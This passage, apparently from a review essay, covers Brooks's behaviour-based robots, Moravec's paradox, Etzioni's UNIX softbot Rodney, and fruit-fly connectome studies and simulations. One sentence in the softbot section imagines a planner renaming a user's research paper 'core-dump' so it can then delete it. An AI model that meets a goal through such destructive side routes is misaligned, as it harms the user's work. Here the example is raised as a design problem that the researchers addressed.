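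Allen, the first robot of this kind, had sonars, which measure distance by timing echoes, and odometry, which estimates how far the robot has travelled from the turning of its wheels. Brooks describes three layers:

1. **Avoid obstacles.** This layer senses distances through the sonars. It treats each echo as a force pushing the robot away from whatever reflected the sound, and the force weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up all the forces and, if the total is large enough, outputs a direction in which to move. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is moving forward and something is right in front of it.
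2. **Wander.** This layer needs a timer and the force that the avoidance layer has already calculated. About every ten seconds it produces a new random heading. It adds the avoidance force to this heading and outputs the resulting direction.
3. **Head for distant places.** This layer uses the sonars to look for somewhere far away and outputs a heading towards it. It then uses odometry to check where the robot has actually gone, and corrects the heading.

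A higher layer takes control by suppression. Its connection joins the one that carries the lower layer's messages, and each message it sends replaces the lower layer's messages for two ticks of the clock, or about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots. The higher layer has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it breaks down and stops sending them, the lower layer takes over again almost at once. Lower layers never need rewriting, so the designer can test the avoidance layer thoroughly before adding anything else.

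If a wall one metre to Allen's left pushes it to the right with a force of 1, a person standing two metres ahead pushes it backwards with a force of ¼. With only the avoidance layer, Allen backs away to the right. If the wandering layer is added and its random heading is straight ahead with a strength of 1, the net forward force is 1 − ¼ = ¾ and the sideways force is still 1, so Allen moves forward and to the right, at about 53 degrees from straight ahead.

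The third layer replaces the random heading with one towards the far end of the corridor. The avoidance force still bends Allen's path around the person. Once Allen is past, odometry may show that it is one metre too far to the right with ten metres left to go. The third layer then outputs a heading about six degrees to the left.

No layer of Allen contains a plan to step around a person and then return to its course, though someone watching might say that Allen planned this. The avoidance layer has only the latest echoes, the wandering layer has a heading that expires within seconds, and the third layer has a destination but no route to it. The destination is still a kind of goal, and the heading is a representation in the broad sense of the word. But Allen never compares possible sequences of actions, so it avoids the exponential search that a symbolic planner performs. A longer journey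 takes more time but requires no more computation at each tick.

The number of combinations may still become a problem for the designer. With three layers, there are three pairs that could interfere. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, and can be active or inactive in 4,096 combinations. In 1990 Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to work together as a problem he still had to solve. He also admitted that nothing guarantees in advance that useful behaviour will emerge from simple layers, and compared this with the faith that symbolic AI researchers place in their heuristics.

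### What the robots could do

Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone came near, then scurry away without hitting anything. It depended on a separate computer, but its successors, Tom and Jerry, showed how little computation such behaviour needs. They were toy cars, each with four sensors that could detect only whether something was close. A three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates made them wander, avoid obstacles and chase moving things without running into them.

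Herbert had a harder job, which was to find empty drink cans in people's offices and bring them back. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, allowed it to store nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours sent no messages to each other. They coordinated through their effects on the world:

- A laser system detected a can-like shape and steered the robot until the can was in front of the arm.
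- The arm's controller monitored the wheels, and when they stopped turning, it began to move the arm.
- Sensors on the arm guided the hand until it had a finger on each side of the can.
- The hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers.
- The arm drew back when the hand had closed.

Because the hand reacted to anything between its fingers, a person could give Herbert a can, and it would carry on as if it had found the can itself. To get home, it followed rules such as turning left after going south through a door. It had one set of rules for when its fingers were empty and another for when they held something, and Connell chose the two sets so that the second would lead the robot back the way it had come.

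According to Brooks, Herbert found cans in some tens of trials, picked up a can over 100 times and navigated reliably for many hours, but it did the whole job only once. Brooks blames the hardware, because chips came loose from their sockets after 15 minutes or less on average. He may well be right, but one complete run can't show how often Herbert would have succeeded with better sockets. His complaint about abstraction also partly applies to Herbert, because Connell, not the robot, decided that can-shaped things were important and worked out which way to turn at the doors. Unlike in the monkey problem, though, Connell's choices had to work with real sensor readings in a cluttered office.

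Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed a kilogram, walked over rough ground with 12 motors and no central record of where it was or even where any one leg was. Brooks lists layers that let it stand up, then walk without sensing anything, then adjust to uneven ground by measuring the force on its legs, then lift its feet over obstacles, and finally follow a person by their body heat. Pattie Maes and Brooks also programmed an early six-legged robot to learn to coordinate its legs. After about 20 trials per leg, over a minute or two, it settled into the tripod gait common among insects, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing forward.

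Herbert's rules could lead it back only to where it had started, but Maja Mataric's robot Toto could go to any landmark it had already found. Whenever Toto found a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a small group of finite state machines became the "place" for that landmark and linked to its neighbours. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that activated the destination. The activation spread from place to place, adding up the distances, until it reached the robot's current position and gave the direction of the shortest route. Toto therefore had a map, though no central program read it. Brooks says such a robot can make plans, though not of the traditional kind. The method is fast because finding the shortest route is a polynomial problem, but it doesn't help with problems that involve a combinatorial explosion of steps.

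All of these robots did a few things their designers had chosen. None could learn an entirely new behaviour, and an attempt to produce new behaviours by simulated evolution failed. Brooks says that even a later six-legged robot with more than 150 sensors was nowhere near as complex as an insect. He accepted that nobody could yet say whether the approach would work for arbitrarily complex systems. But he rejected the compromise of putting a symbolic planner on top of reactive layers, and expected thought and consciousness to emerge eventually without anyone programming them in. His robots provided good evidence about walking and avoiding obstacles, but almost none about thought.

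### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec made a closely related point in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, though it is surprising only if one expects the same tasks to be hard for machines and people.

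Moravec had experienced this difficulty with the Cart, his robot at Stanford. It estimated its position from camera images and moved so slowly that shadows shifted with the sun during a run. These changes caused errors, and the robot failed.

His explanation is evolutionary, like Brooks's, but it does not rely on evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. Natural selection has refined perception and movement so thoroughly that people perceive and move without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is recent and people are bad at it, so they notice the effort and conclude that the task is hard. For example, a chess player notices the effort of choosing each move in a difficult game but does not know how she recognises the pieces.

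The abstraction objection suggests another explanation, which doesn't involve evolution. A programmer can describe the rules and board of draughts completely, but nobody can write down the rules for recognising a cup from any angle. If this is the main reason for the gap, machines that learn from examples should close much of it without repeating evolution's work, and in object recognition they largely have.

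### Does AI need robots?

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni agreed with Brooks that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but he denied that this requires a body. *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and that an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Software is cheaper to experiment with, and it lets researchers avoid problems of perception and movement. Etzioni considers these problems difficult but peripheral, and he thinks they had crowded out the central questions of AI in Brooks's work with robots.

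Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, in *Building Softbots for UNIX*, describe Rodney, a software robot, or "softbot", that worked in the UNIX operating system. Some commands served as its limbs, such as those that move or compress a file, and others as its senses, such as the one that lists the files in a directory. A user could tell it to compress, at midnight, all files over ten megabytes that had been unchanged for more than a week. Nobody had simplified this environment for Rodney. It contained too many files for Rodney to keep track of them all, and the information Rodney did have went out of date as people logged in and renamed things.

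Unlike Brooks's robots, Rodney had explicit goals and a symbolic planner. Ordinary planners of the time assumed complete knowledge, so Etzioni and his colleagues allowed facts to be unknown as well as true or false, and let Rodney carry out part of a plan to gather information before finishing the rest. They also had to distinguish finding something out from making it true. If a user wants to delete a file called "core-dump", a planner that may achieve its goals by any means could rename the user's research paper "core-dump" and then delete it. Rodney therefore had a type of goal that it could achieve only by gathering information. By 1994 its successor could use the wider internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) lists email and file transfer among the successor's effectors and early search tools among its sensors.

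*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses Etzioni's argument to reduce Brooks's proposal to two parts, which are to start with whole agents and to build them without a central controller. If softbots can do the same job, a body is not essential. The article also says that softbots have no models or central control, but the softbot Rodney had a planner and a central store of beliefs, so it kept only the first part of Brooks's proposal.

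Etzioni was right that an agent can deal with a real and changing environment without a body. But UNIX, where his software agent Rodney worked, already divides its contents into files with names, sizes and owners. Because the designers of UNIX had done this abstraction, Rodney's success is little evidence of whether a symbolic planner could cope with a kitchen. Etzioni was content to leave out the problem of abstraction, which Brooks considered to be most of intelligence.

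Brooks went further and held that perception and movement are a necessary basis for higher intelligence. The AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 are strong evidence against this, since they have no bodies. He could answer that they learned from the writings of people who have bodies, but that would still mean that a machine does not need a body of its own.

Etzioni's approach has also proved useful for robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reviews systems in which AI agents developed for writing software now write programs for robots, in several cases with little or no modification. The agent writes some code, runs it, reads the result and edits the code, as it would for any other program. Testing is the difficult part, because a program can run without an error message even when the robot fails at its task, for example by dropping a cup.

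## How does a fly perceive and act without a central plan?

Brooks modelled his robots on insects, but nobody at the time had a full wiring diagram of an insect to compare them with. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) comes close to supplying one. It maps the brain of an adult fruit fly and its ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. The brain has about 140,000 neurons and the cord about 20,000. About 1,300 descending neurons run from the brain through the neck to the cord, and about 1,800 ascending neurons run the other way. Earlier connectomes mapped brains and cords separately, so researchers could match only a minority of the neurons that pass through the neck, and they usually could not trace a signal all the way from the eye to the leg.

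Bates and colleagues wanted to know whether everything in the fly passes through a central pathway that perceives, selects an action and then coordinates the muscles, or whether many small controllers each handle part of the job and affect one another only loosely.

### How the map was made

The team removed the brain and nerve cord of one female fly in under five minutes, fixed and stained them, and cut them into 7,010 slices, each 45 nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographed every slice. Neural networks then traced each cell from slice to slice, marked the synapses and predicted which chemical each neuron releases. The software made many mistakes, which 155 people corrected over about three and a half years, doing nearly 39 person-years of work.

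The team matched 147,846 neurons to known cell types by comparing their shapes and connections with those in earlier maps. They also worked out which muscle, gland or sense organ most of the outermost neurons serve. This let them start from the body and work inwards, whereas most earlier studies started deep in the brain.

### How the influence measure works

The map shows which neurons connect to which, but most signals pass through several neurons on the way to a muscle. To estimate how strongly one neuron could affect another, Bates and colleagues calculated a score they call influence.

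Suppose a touch sensor supplies 20 of the 100 synapses onto an intermediate neuron, which supplies 30 of the 100 synapses onto a motor neuron. A constant signal of 1 in the sensor produces 0.2 in the intermediate neuron and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the motor neuron. If the sensor also supplies 5 of the motor neuron's 100 synapses directly, this adds 0.05, for a total of 0.11.

For the whole nervous system, the calculation is

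r = s + Ws + W²s + W³s + …

Here s lists the neurons that receive the artificial signal, and W gives the share of each neuron's synapses that come from every other neuron. Ws adds up all the one-step routes, W²s all the two-step routes, and so on. The sum equals (I − W)⁻¹s, where I is the identity matrix, so a computer can find it without following each route. The team scaled W to keep the sum finite and left out connections of fewer than five synapses. Since the signal shrinks at every step, they took the logarithm of the result and added 24 to avoid negative scores. They used a laptop to do this for about 24 billion pairs of neurons.

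The score roughly measures how short and thick the wiring between two neurons is. It doesn't distinguish excitation from inhibition. If the intermediate neuron in the example inhibits the motor neuron, touching the sensor will tend to relax the muscle, but the score will be the same as if the muscle contracted. The calculation is also linear, so doubling the signal doubles the response at every step, whereas a real neuron may stay silent until its input passes a threshold. Bates and colleagues say the scores are "no substitute for experiments".

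### From local loops to behaviour

The nervous system acts on the body through roughly 1,000 effector neurons. Most of them are motor neurons, and the rest release hormones or control internal organs. The main finding is that in most of the 14 body parts the team compared, effector neurons receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part. The motor neurons of the pharynx, for example, are most strongly influenced by sensors in the pharynx. When the pharynx moves, it changes what those sensors detect, which changes the next movement. This local feedback loop runs partly through the body.

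Longer connections link the loops. Sensors in the crop, where a fly stores food, also influence the pharynx, perhaps to slow feeding if the crop is filling too fast. Many of the longest connections use ascending and descending neurons. The team sorted these neurons into 17 clusters by their connections and tentatively linked 13 of them to behaviours such as walking, grooming, feeding, steering in flight and responding to threats. The threat cluster receives signals from visual neurons that detect approaching objects. It influences the leg and wing muscles and hormone cells, which may release energy for an escape.

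Landing shows how such circuits could produce an orderly sequence without a stored plan. One descending neuron responds to a surface looming ahead and is wired to extend the legs. An ascending neuron receives signals from sensors in the legs and is wired to inhibit the descending one. If the wiring works as it appears to, the legs extend as the surface approaches and stop extending when they touch it. Contact triggers the second step, much as Herbert's hand closed when a can interrupted the beam between its fingers.

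Other circuits could settle conflicts between behaviours. A neuron in the threat cluster is wired so that it could stiffen all six legs and, through a second neuron, inhibit a third that promotes walking. A threatened fly could then brace itself and stop walking without comparing the two options centrally. Bates and colleagues liken this arrangement to Brooks's subsumption architecture.

The fly has 1,316 descending neurons, more than its 1,031 effector neurons, and descending neurons within a cluster have slightly different inputs and outputs. A few might be enough if the brain only issued commands such as "walk" or "groom". The larger number and the variation fit a system that makes many fine adjustments in parallel, but they don't rule out a central planner, which could also use many channels to send detailed instructions.

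### Are the brain's higher regions "not essential for action"?

The mushroom body and the central complex are the parts of the fly's brain most likely to house anything resembling thought. The mushroom body learns associations, such as which smells accompany food or pain, and the central complex handles navigation. When Bates and colleagues divided the brain and cord into 13 networks, 10 had more than the median influence on at least one group of effector neurons. The other three were the network around the central complex and the two smell networks, which include most of the mushroom body. Their output neurons strongly influence only a few types of ascending and descending neurons, mainly ones involved in walking and steering.

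Bates and colleagues conclude that these regions supervise some actions and are "not essential for action" in general. For example, one output neuron of the mushroom body is wired to inhibit a descending neuron that makes the fly back away from something unpleasant. If the fly has learned that a smell is safe, this output neuron could suppress the retreat. Without it, the retreat circuit would still work, but what the fly had learned would not affect the circuit. They also cite evidence that disrupting the mushroom body or the central complex has only limited and specific effects on behaviour.

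A fly still needs its brain. According to *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, a headless fly can get back on its feet when knocked over, and grooms itself when something bends its bristles. It does not walk, although it takes a few steps if prodded. *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of the male fly's nerve cord, reports that artificial stimulation can make the cord of a headless fly produce the rhythms of walking, flight and courtship song. The cord can therefore generate the movements, but it usually needs signals from the head to start them and put them to use.

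In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) tested what the brain contributes. They used light to activate small sets of descending neurons, each of which can set off a whole behaviour in an intact fly. The set for forward walking excited 32 other descending neurons in the brain, the set for grooming the antennae excited 23, and the set for backward walking excited 14. Removing the head left the ends of the stimulated neurons in the nerve cord but cut off the others. The flies could still walk backward, but forward walking and grooming needed the missing neurons. Some actions that seem to need only a simple command therefore depend on descending neurons working together in the brain, even if they don't need the mushroom body or the central complex.

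In their discussion, Bates and colleagues relate the fly to three theories. In the classical "sandwich" theory, a central executive handles cognition between sensing and action. In the psychologist James Gibson's ecological theory, sensing connects directly to action, with no central executive or internal representations. Theories of embodied cognition, which draw on robots like those of Brooks, fall between the two, and representations have a limited role in them. Bates and colleagues favour the third view. They use robotics to interpret the fly's wiring, and do not claim that the fly shows how to build an artificial intelligence.

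The local loops are weaker evidence against the sandwich than they may seem. Vertebrates also have such loops, in the spinal cord and brainstem, yet people make plans. A person crossing a room to fetch a cup relies on fast loops to move the legs, but the plan to fetch it comes from elsewhere. Influence also falls with every step along the wiring, so neurons close to a muscle tend to score higher than a region that decides where the animal should go. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, Rachel Wilson, who helped make the map, calls it "kind of a mystery" how the cognitive regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections.

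The map has gaps. Only 18 percent of its synapses have an identified cell on both sides, because the software found many synapses on fragments that nobody has yet assigned to a neuron. The male nerve cord map captured 42 percent of its connections. Where the new map and earlier ones can be compared, they agree well on the strengths of connections between known cell types, so the missing synapses may be spread fairly evenly. But maps made by similar methods could also agree because they share the same gaps.

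Only about 9 percent of the ascending and descending neurons had known functions, so the behavioural labels for most of the others are inferences from wiring. The sorting method put the giant neurons that trigger an escape take-off in a cluster for taste and touch, and the team had to move them by hand. The wiring data all come from one female, which turned right in 70 percent of 582 choices in a maze, putting her at the 97th percentile for handedness. The Transmitter reports that researchers have found mismatches between wiring and function in fruit flies and roundworms. The local loops appear in almost every part of the body, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one fly, but the account of any single circuit is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

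### How an insect keeps track of the way home

The central complex best shows what supervision might consist of, because researchers can describe one of its computations almost cell by cell. *I2Bot* (2025), a paper on simulating insect navigation, notes that desert ants can return accurately to their nest after travelling hundreds of metres. They do this by path integration, continually adding up their headings and distances to maintain a vector that points home. Fruit flies have no nest, but *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023) reports that they also use path integration, over shorter distances, to explore and then return to food.

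*An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain* (Stone, Webb and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from two kinds of neuron that converge in the central complex. Compass neurons respond to the polarisation of light from the sky, and speed neurons respond to the movement of the scene across the eye. The team also identified cells that could add up these signals, and proposed a complete circuit with a known type of neuron for each step. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) gives the circuit's equations.

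Eight compass cells form a ring, one for every 45 degrees. They inhibit one another so that their activity settles into a single smooth wave, whose position around the ring depends on the insect's heading. Integrator cells, two for each direction, combine the compass signal with the speed signal. If we leave out noise and some details of how the cells respond, travelling a distance d with heading θ changes the integrator cells for direction α by −d cos(θ − α). The minus sign makes the total point back towards home.

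Suppose an insect leaves its nest and walks 40 metres east and then 30 metres north:

| Direction of cells | After 40 m east | Change from 30 m north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| North-east | −28.3 | −21.2 | −49.5 |
| East | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| South-east | −28.3 | 21.2 | −7.1 |
| South | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| South-west | 28.3 | 21.2 | 49.5 |
| West | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| North-west | 28.3 | −21.2 | 7.1 |

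A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so in the model each cell starts at a middle level, and the figures show how far it rises or falls from there. The totals again form a wave, with a height of √(40² + 30²) = 50 and a peak 53 degrees west of south, between the south-west and west cells. Home is 50 metres away in that direction.

This works because of the wave shape. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021) points out that two such waves of the same frequency always add up to another one, so adding the activity cell by cell is the same as adding vectors. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* (2023) describes another circuit that uses this property. It adds four vectors to calculate which way a fly is travelling, which may differ from the way it faces. Two vectors would be enough in theory, but each group of neurons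 can signal only one direction along its axis, so the fly needs a separate group for the opposite direction.

The steering cells come in two sets, one for each side. Both receive the heading from the compass, but one set receives the home vector shifted one column to the left and the other receives it shifted one column to the right. In effect, the circuit compares how well the insect would be facing home if it turned 45 degrees either way. The insect in the example is still facing north, so a left turn would point it north-west, where the total is 7.1, and a right turn would point it north-east, where the total is −49.5. It turns left because that total is higher. Once it faces home, both sides give 50 × cos 45°, or about 35, and it walks straight ahead.

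The two sides also balance when the insect faces directly away from home, but then the slightest deviation to either side makes it turn round. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (2024) describes a type of neuron that is most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and these neurons may also help it turn round.

Integration continues on the way back. Each metre lowers the wave by one, and after 50 metres all the totals are back to zero. The steering signal is then too weak to distinguish from noise, and the insect wanders in search of the nest. Le Moël and colleagues simulated 827 outward journeys by random walk, and their model insect got home every time. Its return paths were fairly direct, with the straight-line distance averaging 90 percent of the distance walked. The circuit can therefore guide a simulated insect home, but it is less certain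 that bees use exactly this circuit, since Stone and colleagues identified the integrator cells only as likely candidates.

The circuit also avoids a combinatorial explosion. An insect that takes 20 steps, each in one of eight directions, could have followed about a billion billion routes, but it doesn't have to remember or compare them. All routes that end in the same place produce the same totals. A longer journey needs no more cells and no more work per step, although real cells can store only a limited distance.

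### Is the home vector a representation?

The home vector seems to qualify as a representation. It stands for the direction and distance of a nest the insect may not be able to see or smell, and the steering cells use it that way. It can also be wrong. If an experimenter carries an ant somewhere else, the integrator cells do not register the move, and the vector leads the ant to a place with no nest. Le Moël and colleagues cite experiments in which ants partly adjusted their memory of where the food was after such a mismatch.

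In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held flies in place on a floating ball. The flies walked in a steady direction relative to a bright bar that served as a sun. One group of neurons tracked the fly's heading, and another, called FC2, seemed to track its goal direction. When the researchers suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, the activity of the heading neurons moved with it, but FC2 activity stayed where it was, and the flies turned back towards their old course.

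The researchers then used light to activate FC2 neurons at one of two places separated by about half the structure's width. If position in the structure represents direction, the flies should have switched between two headings about 180 degrees apart. Their headings differed by 166 degrees on average, and flies without the light-sensitive protein did not switch this way. A third type of neuron receives both signals and compares them. Blocking the output of some of these neurons made flies worse at keeping to a chosen direction.

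Treating FC2 activity as a goal direction allowed researchers to predict where the flies would turn, and it explains why different movements can serve the same goal. A follower of Gibson could object that this activity is only part of a chain of causes, and that talk of representation adds nothing, but the same is true of the memory in a computer. These results count against the theory that flies have no representations at all. They fit Brooks's position much better, since he rejected only the traditional kind. The link between a neuron in the fly's compass and an outside direction is also temporary. It differs from fly to fly, and *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* (2026) requires only that it stay consistent for as long as the behaviour needs it.

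The home vector is not a symbol, because the insect cannot freely recombine its parts. Unlike John's concept of a pen in Kirsh's example, the integrator cells for "west" can only help represent a direction and a distance. Their pattern of activity is also graded, so a small change in it means a small change in direction, whereas changing one letter of "pen" can produce a word for something quite different.

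Shortcuts make this less clear-cut, because they require an insect to combine two memories into something new. Le Moël and colleagues added a hypothetical neuron to the model that stores the home vector whenever the insect finds food. Suppose one feeder is 40 metres east of the nest, and another is 30 metres north of the first. At the second feeder, the home vector is 40 metres west and 30 metres south. If the insect subtracts the vector it stored at the first feeder, 40 metres west, it is left with 30 metres south, which is the direct route to the first feeder, even if the insect has never taken it. Combining vectors this way can only produce another vector. Whether bees also have maps is a separate dispute.

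The vector is also not a plan, because it contains no sequence of actions. At each moment it produces a turn to the left or right, and the next turn depends on where the insect has ended up. If the insect has to go around a rock, the integrator cells add the detour to the total and the vector points home from the new position, so there is no plan to repair. The vector doesn't represent obstacles, so in the simulations a separate reflex steers the insect away from them. An insect with only these two mechanisms could get stuck in a dead end between it and its nest, because getting out requires first walking away from the nest.

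## How far have machines that act without symbolic plans come?

Brooks designed every layer of his robots himself. Engineers who want a machine to act without a symbolic plan can now also use the wiring diagram of a real insect, or training, in which a computer adjusts the numbers in a network until the network does a task well. Some research groups copy a fly's nervous system and train nothing, some copy the wiring and train the rest, and others train networks that are not based on insects. The conclusions we can draw about brains depend on which parts came from the animal, which came from training and which an engineer set by hand.

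### Computer copies of a fly's brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working model of the fruit fly's brain, built from its connectome, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. When a neuron fires, it raises the voltage of the neurons it connects to if it releases an excitatory chemical, and lowers it if it releases an inhibitory one. The size of the change is proportional to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and the effect soon fades. A neuron fires when enough increases arrive close together to bring its voltage to −45 millivolts, and then it returns to rest.

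The connections and synapse counts come from the connectome, and software predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. The electrical properties, which are the same for every neuron, come from earlier research on flies. The team set only one number freely, the strength of a single synapse, and did not train the model.

The team tested the model mainly on feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation, but after the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did, as did 4 of the other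 95.

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting no effect for every type would have been right about 92. For this reason, Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 predictions they could test were correct, and also that 84 percent were correct when this experiment is excluded. The surprising predictions are better evidence. Researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e made flies approach food, but the model predicted that they suppress feeding, and in real flies they did. The model also correctly predicted that one group of touch neurons would fail to activate a grooming neuron despite having 78 direct synapses onto it.

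Some of the errors occur because every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. In a real fly, activating an inhibitory neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, perhaps because it silences another inhibitory neuron that was holding the movement back. The model does not reproduce this effect. It also leaves out hunger and other internal states, signalling chemicals that spread beyond a single synapse, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons.

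### Giving the copy a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected this brain model to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, and eventually a human one. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more modest about what the company has achieved. In Eon's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. The program repeats this cycle:

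1. The virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two types control turning and one controls forward speed, while others start grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate the movements of real flies, convert these signals into movements of a body with 87 joints.
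5. The body moves for 15 milliseconds. This changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

The copied brain therefore supplies only the step between sensory input and movement. The leg movements came from training, and Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly a stimulus activates a sensory neuron and how sharply a given firing rate turns the body. Eon compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. It uses only a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000. The program also sends the brain signals from a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon calls these "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. Neurons that detect an approaching object can activate escape neurons in the brain model, but the body has no escape behaviour.

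Chalmers's argument from emulation requires a copy that reproduces approximate patterns of behaviour. Eon's fly does this for a few behaviours, but controllers outside the copy produce much of the movement. Eon warns against treating the result as proof that wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

Later projects included the nerve cord, so that motor neurons in the model could drive the legs. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 neurons built from Bates and colleagues' map, with the same settings as the earlier brain model. Two fixed rules connect the network to a simulated body. One converts smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons. The other converts the activity of the leg motor neurons into steps, and scales the turns by the output of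 the mushroom body and of one pair of steering neurons.

The simulated flies walked through nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour, many of them behind walls, and reached 95 percent of the sources. When the network was rewired so that each neuron kept its number of connections but had random partners, the flies reached 18 percent. A random walk at the same speed reached 7 percent.

This may be weaker evidence than it looks that a fly's wiring can guide a body without training. Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system in *The cyborg fly* and found that the navigation came from a hand-written rule. The network contributed only a single number, for how attractive or repellent the odour was. If rewiring spoils that number, the fly will stop heading for the odour, even if the wiring played no other part in navigation. The fall from 95 to 18 percent may therefore show only that the real wiring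 registers an odour as attractive.

Muñoz Arias also ran two whole fly connectomes, one from a female and one from a male, in simulated bodies. Both simulated flies extended the proboscis in response to sugar and resisted when something pushed a leg joint. The leg reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests in which Muñoz Arias varied the simulated muscles or replaced them with motors. But neither fly could hold its body up. The flies stepped with one or two legs at a time when on six legs and tipped over, and they could not fly stably without a separate trained controller.

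The reflexes fit the local loops that Bates and colleagues found. The lack of coordination may come from how the neurons were simulated, which is a simpler explanation than something central being missing. When Muñoz Arias simulated the leg circuits with neurons that fire in separate pulses, at most 5 percent of 4,320 runs produced a walking rhythm. When the neurons' activity varied smoothly instead, and they received a steady command, the male's circuits, with the same wiring as before, produced a rhythm in about five of the six legs on average.

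A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how excitable each neuron is. Minnick and colleagues ran into the same problem with smell. An odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the cells that encode smells in a real fly's mushroom body. In the model it activated 68 percent, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. The team had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent to get a realistic response.

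### Controllers that borrow the wiring

Training can fill in what the connectome leaves out. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the connections and synapse counts of a fly's brain as the fixed structure of a controller for a simulated fly. Each neuron's state is a list of 32 numbers instead of a single voltage. At every step, a neuron adds up the states of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by the number of synapses. A small trained network, the same for all neurons, then calculates the neuron's new state.

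The team also trained a separate set of numbers for each neuron, which can represent properties such as excitability. Other trained networks convert sensor readings into activity in the sensory neurons, and another converts the activity of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body. This last network has to replace the nerve cord, because the connectome covers only the brain.

The controller first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already make the simulated fly walk, then improved by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). It learned to start walking, walk straight and turn. A version for flight learned to adjust a wing-beat pattern that the simulator supplied.

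Jin and colleagues trained several other networks the same way. The table shows how many degrees the fly's body pointed away from the required direction during slow straight walking and during the fastest turn in this comparison, about 400 degrees a second.

| Controller | Slow straight walk | Fastest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with synapse counts | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equally strong | 4.91 | 11.00 |
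| Fly wiring, equally strong, no separate numbers for each neuron | 5.00 | 13.23 |
| Rewired network, all connections equally strong | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Ordinary neural network | 6.76 | 13.90 |
| Completely random network | 12.11 | 125.36 |

During imitation, the fly-wired network also learned more from each update than the others did. This is evidence that the wiring provides a useful inductive bias. However, the fly-wired network needs more memory and more computation per step than an ordinary one, so learning more from each update doesn't mean that training takes fewer resources.

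The fly wiring's advantage is smaller than it first appears, because the rewired network had connections of equal strength and should be compared with the second row of the table. In that comparison, the fly wiring's lead at the fastest turn shrinks from 5.3 degrees to 2.6. Without the separate numbers for each neuron, the fly-wired network does about as well as the rewired one, which still has them. On the slow straight walk, though, the fly wiring keeps a lead of almost three degrees in every version. The ordinary network's result is also hard to interpret. It had four hidden layers of 512 units, as did the teacher network, so a network of that size can do the task. The ordinary network's larger errors may therefore come from how it was trained.

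Other researchers have found that such comparisons can easily mislead. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, studied a network based on the fly's visual system that learned to detect the direction of motion. After five training steps, its error was 0.51, against 0.70 for a random network. But both started from settings already adapted to the fly's wiring. When both started from the same untrained settings, the difference disappeared. Dhiman trained them for at most ten steps, so a difference could emerge with more training.

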